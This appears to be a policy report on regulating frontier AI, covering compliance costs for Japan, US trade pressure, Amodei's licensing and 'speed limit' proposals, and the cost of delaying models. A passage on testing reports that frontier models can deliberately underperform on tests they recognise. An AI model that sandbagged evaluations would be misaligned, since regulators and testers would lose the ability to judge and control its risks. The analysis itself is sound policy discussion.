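A developer will usually stay in a country if it earns more there than the law costs. Suppose M is its yearly profit from the country and C is the extra yearly cost of complying, including the penalties it expects to pay. It has a financial reason to stay if:

M > C

If a separate national report costs a developer $4 million a year, it is easily worth paying for in a large market that brings in $500 million in annual profit, or a medium-sized one that brings in $100 million. In a small market that brings in $3 million, the developer would save $1 million a year by leaving.

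Ritchie and colleagues warn that Britain's limited market leaves it open to "regulatory flight" if it requires things that companies do not already do. They think the EU is more likely than Britain to set rules that companies then follow worldwide. They add that strict British rules might deny people the benefits of AI without making the world much safer, because developers would continue to train the same models elsewhere. Losing access to a model might not protect Japan from the dangers it has in mind either, because a criminal in another country could still use the model to attack a Japanese hospital.

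A developer may leave a small market even if staying would be profitable, because it expects other countries to copy a costly rule once it complies. Meta blocked news on Facebook in Australia for about a week in February 2021 while parliament considered a law to make platforms pay publishers. The government amended the bill, and Meta restored news. When Canada passed a similar law, Meta removed news there in August 2023. In both countries it kept the rest of Facebook running and removed only the news that would have triggered payments.

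Competition between developers helps the government enforce the law. If OpenAI left Japan, many of its customers would move to Google or Anthropic, and some would never return. A threat to leave is more believable when several developers make it together, or when the developer making it has a much better model than the others.

Japan has enough customers that foreign developers can be expected to cooperate with modest demands. In December 2025, Apple opened iPhones in Japan to competing app stores because a new Japanese competition law required it. This shows that a large American company will change a product for Japan alone when the market is valuable enough. It is only limited evidence about frontier models, because Apple makes far more money from Japanese phone buyers than a new AI developer makes in Japan.

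### American objections

Japan also has to bargain with the US government. Ritchie and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the Trump administration might treat foreign regulation of American models as overreach. That August, President Trump threatened tariffs and chip export limits against countries whose digital taxes or rules discriminated against American technology companies.

Such threats can work. In June 2025, Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. A tax takes money directly from companies, so the United States may object less to a reporting duty. But Japan relies on the United States for defence as well as trade, and a dispute over AI could harm Japan much more than losing one model would.

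Japan can make the charge of discrimination harder to sustain by applying the same thresholds to American, Chinese and Japanese companies and publishing its reasons for each decision to cover a company. Covering DeepSeek as well as OpenAI would also help. If every company on the first list were American, Japan could point out that American companies make most of the strongest models, but it would still have a political problem.

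Japan's trade commitments allow reporting duties. Its digital trade agreement with the United States, in force since 2020, generally prevents either country from demanding source code as a condition of selling software, though a regulator can ask for code in a specific investigation if it is protected against leaks. The agreement also prevents Japan from requiring companies to keep their computers there. A duty to appoint a representative or report an incident requires neither handing over source code nor keeping computers in Japan.

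Even a law that satisfied the US government would not guarantee Japan access to American models. In June 2026, US export controls cut off foreign users from Anthropic's strongest models, and no Japanese concession to developers would have prevented that. Supporting domestic developers and being able to switch suppliers would protect Japan better against this risk than weakening the reporting law.

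### Matching other countries' rules

A government can reduce C by asking companies for what they already produce. Ritchie and colleagues recommend that Britain build on the Hiroshima AI Process, the voluntary commitments that developers made in Seoul, and the EU's requirements for the most powerful models. They argue that this would let Britain set a high standard without driving innovation abroad.

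In the earlier example, suppose the small market accepts a report written for the EU, with a few pages added about local effects. If the yearly cost falls from $4 million to $400,000, the developer keeps $2.6 million of its $3 million profit and has a reason to stay. Matching foreign rules therefore helps small countries most, since large ones could have kept the developer anyway. It also helps domestic companies that want to sell abroad, because they have to learn only one set of rules.

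If a country matches its reporting duties to those in US state laws, it also weakens the complaint that it is singling out American companies. If Japan asks OpenAI for an incident report that California or New York also requires, the company can hardly call the request unreasonable. The White House might still object, since it has also opposed strict state laws.

A country that copies another's rules also copies their gaps. If Japan had adopted California's definition of an incident, it would have had no right to a report on the Hugging Face hack. Japan would also have to decide what to do whenever the EU or California changed its law, and it would have no vote on those changes. It could reduce this problem by accepting foreign forms while keeping its own short list of reportable events.

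Orders are harder to coordinate across countries than reports, because regulators who read the same report may still disagree about whether a model is safe enough. If Japan alone orders a developer to change a model, the developer has to decide whether to change it everywhere, maintain a Japanese version or switch off the affected feature in Japan. The last choice will often be the cheapest. Officials should therefore first ask whether other regulators share their concern, unless the danger is too urgent to wait. A joint request from Japan, Britain and the EU would put much more revenue at stake than one from Japan alone, and the developer could satisfy it with one change to the model.

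## Should the government also be able to delay a model?

Several regulators can get a developer to change a model already in use by making a joint request. Some supporters of regulation think changes at that stage come too late for the most severe risks. By the time officials read a report or collect a fine, the developer has trained the model and often released it. Mehta, who compares AI oversight today with bank regulation before the 2008 financial crisis, points out that discovering a risk does not mean acting on it.

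Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, moved towards this view in 2026. His June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, explains that the company had earlier asked only for transparency because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take. A detailed safety law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks, while reports would supply the evidence for a better law later. Amodei thought the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview provided that evidence.

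He therefore proposed treating frontier models like aircraft, which need a safety certificate before they carry passengers. If a model exceeded a compute threshold, outside testers would examine it for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable.

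### Amodei's November plan

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further and outlined a federal law with five parts. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details:

1. A company would assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
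2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. Officials could block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, a process called recursive self-improvement. For a set period, a developer could not use a much stronger new model to improve later ones.
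5. The law would also moderate how fast AI advances across the industry.

The June proposal dealt mainly with the release of models, while the November plan also covers models that a company uses internally, such as the OpenAI agents behind the summer's hacks. The different kinds of delay in the November plan would affect different people.

| Power | What has to wait | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
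| **Block on release** | Customers' access | Internal use and research |
| **Block on training** | The next model | Sales of existing models |
| **Wait before building a successor** | Research that uses the new model to improve later ones | Sales, safety work, and research with older models |

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen. The newspaper attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. This is some evidence for Amodei's claim that companies need a common rule, since he did not impose the longer wait on his own company.

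Anthropic accepted a larger delay elsewhere, postponing training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

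### The employees' letter

Four months earlier, employees of several AI companies had made a more cautious request in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They also wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

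thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, counted 1,224 signatories and stressed that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. A government could act on the letter without delaying a single model, for instance by paying for ways to check from outside whether a data centre is running a large training job. If it later decided that it needed a delay, it could then find out whether companies were obeying.

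The signatories wanted governments involved because they thought no company or country could slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, the same problem that discourages a developer from being the only one to disclose a danger.

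### Sacks and other objectors

David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture applies better to the testing requirement than to the delay. A delay hurts the company with the best model most, because it can't use its research advantage while its rivals catch up.

Constantin reported that Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI in September to slow down and stop asking for anything in return. On this view, a company that believes its next model is dangerous can already choose not to build it. This is a fair challenge to any chief executive who warns of disaster and keeps training, but one company's restraint does not bind its rivals. Sacks prefers product liability, which would apply to every company, but courts act only after someone has been hurt.

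Amodei agrees with critics of regulation that officials often know too little to judge a complicated trade-off, so their rules can be burdensome and ineffective. He also wants protection against political favouritism, since an official who can block a model can use that power to punish a company for unrelated reasons. The November plan calls for a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

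Tests may also miss dangerous models. Mehta cites evidence that frontier models can deliberately underperform on tests they recognise. If a dangerous model passed, the government's approval would make customers less careful with it. Officials could reduce this risk, but not remove it, by giving testers access to the model's internal workings and to records of its ordinary use.

The wait would be hard to define because it would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities". A developer might train five slightly better models instead of one much better model and argue that none of them qualified. Officials would have to measure the total improvement over a period, such as a year, rather than from one model to the next.

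Developers disagree on how much power officials should have. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Amodei each published a plan in summer 2026. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that all three wanted independent testing and a body led by the United States, but differed over the US government's role. Google has also asked Japan to avoid imposing duties before a model's release.

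### How the United States already delays models

The US government can delay a model without any of these laws. A June 2026 presidential order called for a voluntary arrangement that would give officials access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create any licensing requirement.

On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended the models entirely to comply, so American customers lost them too. The models returned on 1 July, after 19 days. OpenAI then delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 and offered it in restricted tiers. Fortune reports that officials had found abilities in GPT-5.6 similar to those that led to the action against Anthropic.

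In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the national security law website Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice. That description is reasonable. A company may refuse a voluntary review, but it knows that officials have already forced a competitor to withdraw two models, so few managers would treat the government's next request as optional.

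A system in which officials choose which models to delay is probably harder to plan for than a statute that delays every model, even if it delays fewer of them. If a law makes every frontier model wait 30 days, a developer can train the model a month earlier, tell customers when it will arrive and hire staff for the review. If officials instead hold back only one model in ten, for 200 days each, the average delay falls to 20 days. But the developer cannot promise a release date for any model, and a start-up building on a delayed model may run out of money while it waits.

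Secrecy about testing standards makes planning harder, because developers can't design a model to meet a standard they haven't seen. In early November, the government would not disclose how its AI testing framework worked, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Such secrecy hurts smaller companies more, because they have fewer contacts in Washington who might tell them what officials want.

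A statute would improve on the present arrangement only if it settled these questions. A law that let officials block any "unacceptable" risk, with no published tests or deadline, would be just as unpredictable and harder to repeal. A better law would specify the dangers, require published tests, count a model as approved if officials didn't respond within a fixed period, and allow a quick appeal. Congress would also have to limit the use of export controls to block models, or a company could pass the official review and still have its model blocked.

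Such a law is unlikely to pass soon. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and plan to take up AI regulation, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expected the administration to veto it.

### What a delay would cost

A rough price for a delay follows from how fast AI gets cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about 13-fold a year. If a delay held back all progress, the cost at any later date would be higher than it would otherwise have been by a factor of:

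13^(days of delay ÷ 365)

| Delay | Cost compared with no delay |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.1 times |
| 30 days | 1.2 times |
| 60 days | 1.5 times |
| 90 days | 1.9 times |

For example, a task that costs a hospital $1 today would cost about 53 cents in 90 days if progress continued, but still $1 if all progress stopped for those 90 days. Pioneering medical devices waited an extra 7.2 months, and a delay that long would leave the task's cost at 4.7 times what it would have been without the delay.

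The effect of Amodei's wait should be far smaller than 1.5 to 1.9 times, because very little would stop. Customers could use the new model from the day of its release. Chips would keep getting cheaper, engineers would keep making existing models more efficient to run, and developers not covered by the rule would carry on as before. Researchers at the waiting company could also keep using the previous model.

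The company loses more research the more the new model would have sped it up. Suppose the old model doubles the speed of research, which is close to what METR found at Anthropic, and the new one would multiply it by 2.5. In 90 days with the old model, the company does as much research as it would have in 72 days with the new one. Losing those 18 days raises the later cost by about 13% if all progress depends on that company, and by less if it doesn't. The 2.5 is only an assumption, and the loss would grow if the gap between new and old models widened.

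Repeated waits would also increase the cost. Two complete 90-day stops in a row would leave it about 3.5 times higher, so a rule whose cost looks low for one generation of models could have a high cost after several.

Epoch AI's figure measures only how quickly existing abilities get cheaper, so it leaves out part of the loss from a delay. A delayed model might do something that no earlier model could do at any price, such as find a treatment for a disease. Patients who needed the treatment during the delay would lose much more than users waiting for lower prices. Amodei, who began as a biologist hoping to treat major diseases, gives benefits like this as one reason for opposing a general pause.

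### What the time could buy

The benefit of a delay depends on how people use the time. The blog Noahpinion gives better security around biology laboratories and better alignment of AI as examples. Testers could also examine the model for longer, and software companies could fix the weaknesses it had found in their products before criminals got access to a similar model.

Anthropic's own delay shows some of this. Amodei said the delay helped the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is less impressive if most of the issues were trivial, and Anthropic might have fixed many of them without a delay. The staff moves are stronger evidence. Constantin reports that more than 100 technical staff, including several senior leaders of capabilities research, were moving to safety work at the time of the announcement.

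Whether this is worth the cost can be put as a simple condition. Let D be the cost of the delay, H the damage from a catastrophe, and r the amount by which the delay lowers its probability. The delay is worth it if:

r × H > D

If a delay costs $10 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the delay is worthwhile only if r, the reduction in the probability of catastrophe, is more than one percentage point. A reduction of only a tenth of a point would save $1 billion on average, a tenth of what the delay costs. Someone who thinks AI might kill most of humanity will set H, the harm from a catastrophe, so high that even a tiny reduction justifies the delay. Nobody can measure r, and much of the dispute between Amodei and Sacks comes from different guesses about it.

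A delay can also increase the danger. Security teams want the strongest model to find weaknesses before attackers do. If officials keep it from everyone, a hospital may stay vulnerable for another three months while a foreign group develops its own tools. It would usually be safer to let trusted defenders use a model first and delay only general access.

A wait of fixed length is crude because it treats a well-tested model in a sealed environment like a poorly tested one with access to the internet. Mehta proposes controls that tighten automatically with risk. One of the measures, called effective compute-at-risk, multiplies three numbers:

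effective compute-at-risk = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute. A measures how independently the model can act, and R measures how much it could affect. Both A and R range from 0 to 1, relative to the most extreme system in the industry. A model with C of 10²⁶, A of 0.8 and R of 0.1 scores 8 × 10²⁴. If its developer connects it to many more systems and R rises to 0.5, the score rises fivefold to 4 × 10²⁵ without any retraining.

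A higher score would bring more testing, tighter isolation, or a cap on how fast the developer may deploy the model. The score is an estimate, and companies would argue about A and R. But unlike a fixed wait, a formula known in advance would give companies a reason to be careful, because they could shorten the delay by testing more or limiting what the model can reach.

### Rivals abroad

American opponents of delay often argue that China would use the time to catch up. Amodei shares this fear, and he considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He proposes slowing American companies a little and slowing Chinese companies more by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off remote access to data centres, protecting model weights and cracking down on distillation.

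How much delay the United States can accept depends on the length of its lead. If the lead were six months, a 90-day stop would use up half of it. The 18-day loss in the earlier example would use up a tenth, and stronger export controls might recover that time. The plan is fragile, because one theft of model weights could erase the lead at once, whether or not American companies had waited. That strengthens the case for using any delay to improve security first.

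An agreement with China would reduce the problem, but it would need a way to detect cheating. Belfield suggested making access to advanced chips depend on compliance, so a developer that refused oversight could not get enough for a frontier training run. This could work while a few companies control the supply, but it gives China little reason to cooperate if the United States withholds the chips anyway.

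Nearly all the training Japan worries about happens abroad, so Japan could delay a model's release only within Japan. Attackers elsewhere could still use the model, as they could if Japan lost access to it altogether. The power to delay a release therefore adds much less to Japan's safety than to that of the United States, unless other large markets delay the model at the same time.

### When slowing down is the aim

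Some advocates see delay as a goal in itself, whereas most arguments about innovation treat it as a downside of making AI safer. Within nine hours in September 2026, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). The same month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the idea of "racing forward at all costs" absurd (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

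Others would go much further. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, organised a letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Over 50,000 people signed it, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. Mowshowitz also wants slower progress, which is why he supports California's SB 27.

Designing the rule better cannot settle this kind of disagreement. If there were evidence that a wait had cut the pace of research by a fifth, Sacks would count it against the rule and Mowshowitz would count it in the rule's favour. A faster review or a narrower definition would please a company that wants to release its model, but it would defeat the rule's purpose for someone who thinks the next model should come later however well the tests go.

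Lawmakers can find out whether a proposed delay is meant to allow testing or to slow progress by asking whether it should end early if testers finish in ten days and find nothing wrong. People who want time for testing can agree to that, but people who want slower progress can't, and they would have to defend the remaining 50 to 80 days on other grounds. Amodei's plan has both aims. He asks for tests in its second part, while its fifth part would limit the pace of the whole industry even if every model passed them.
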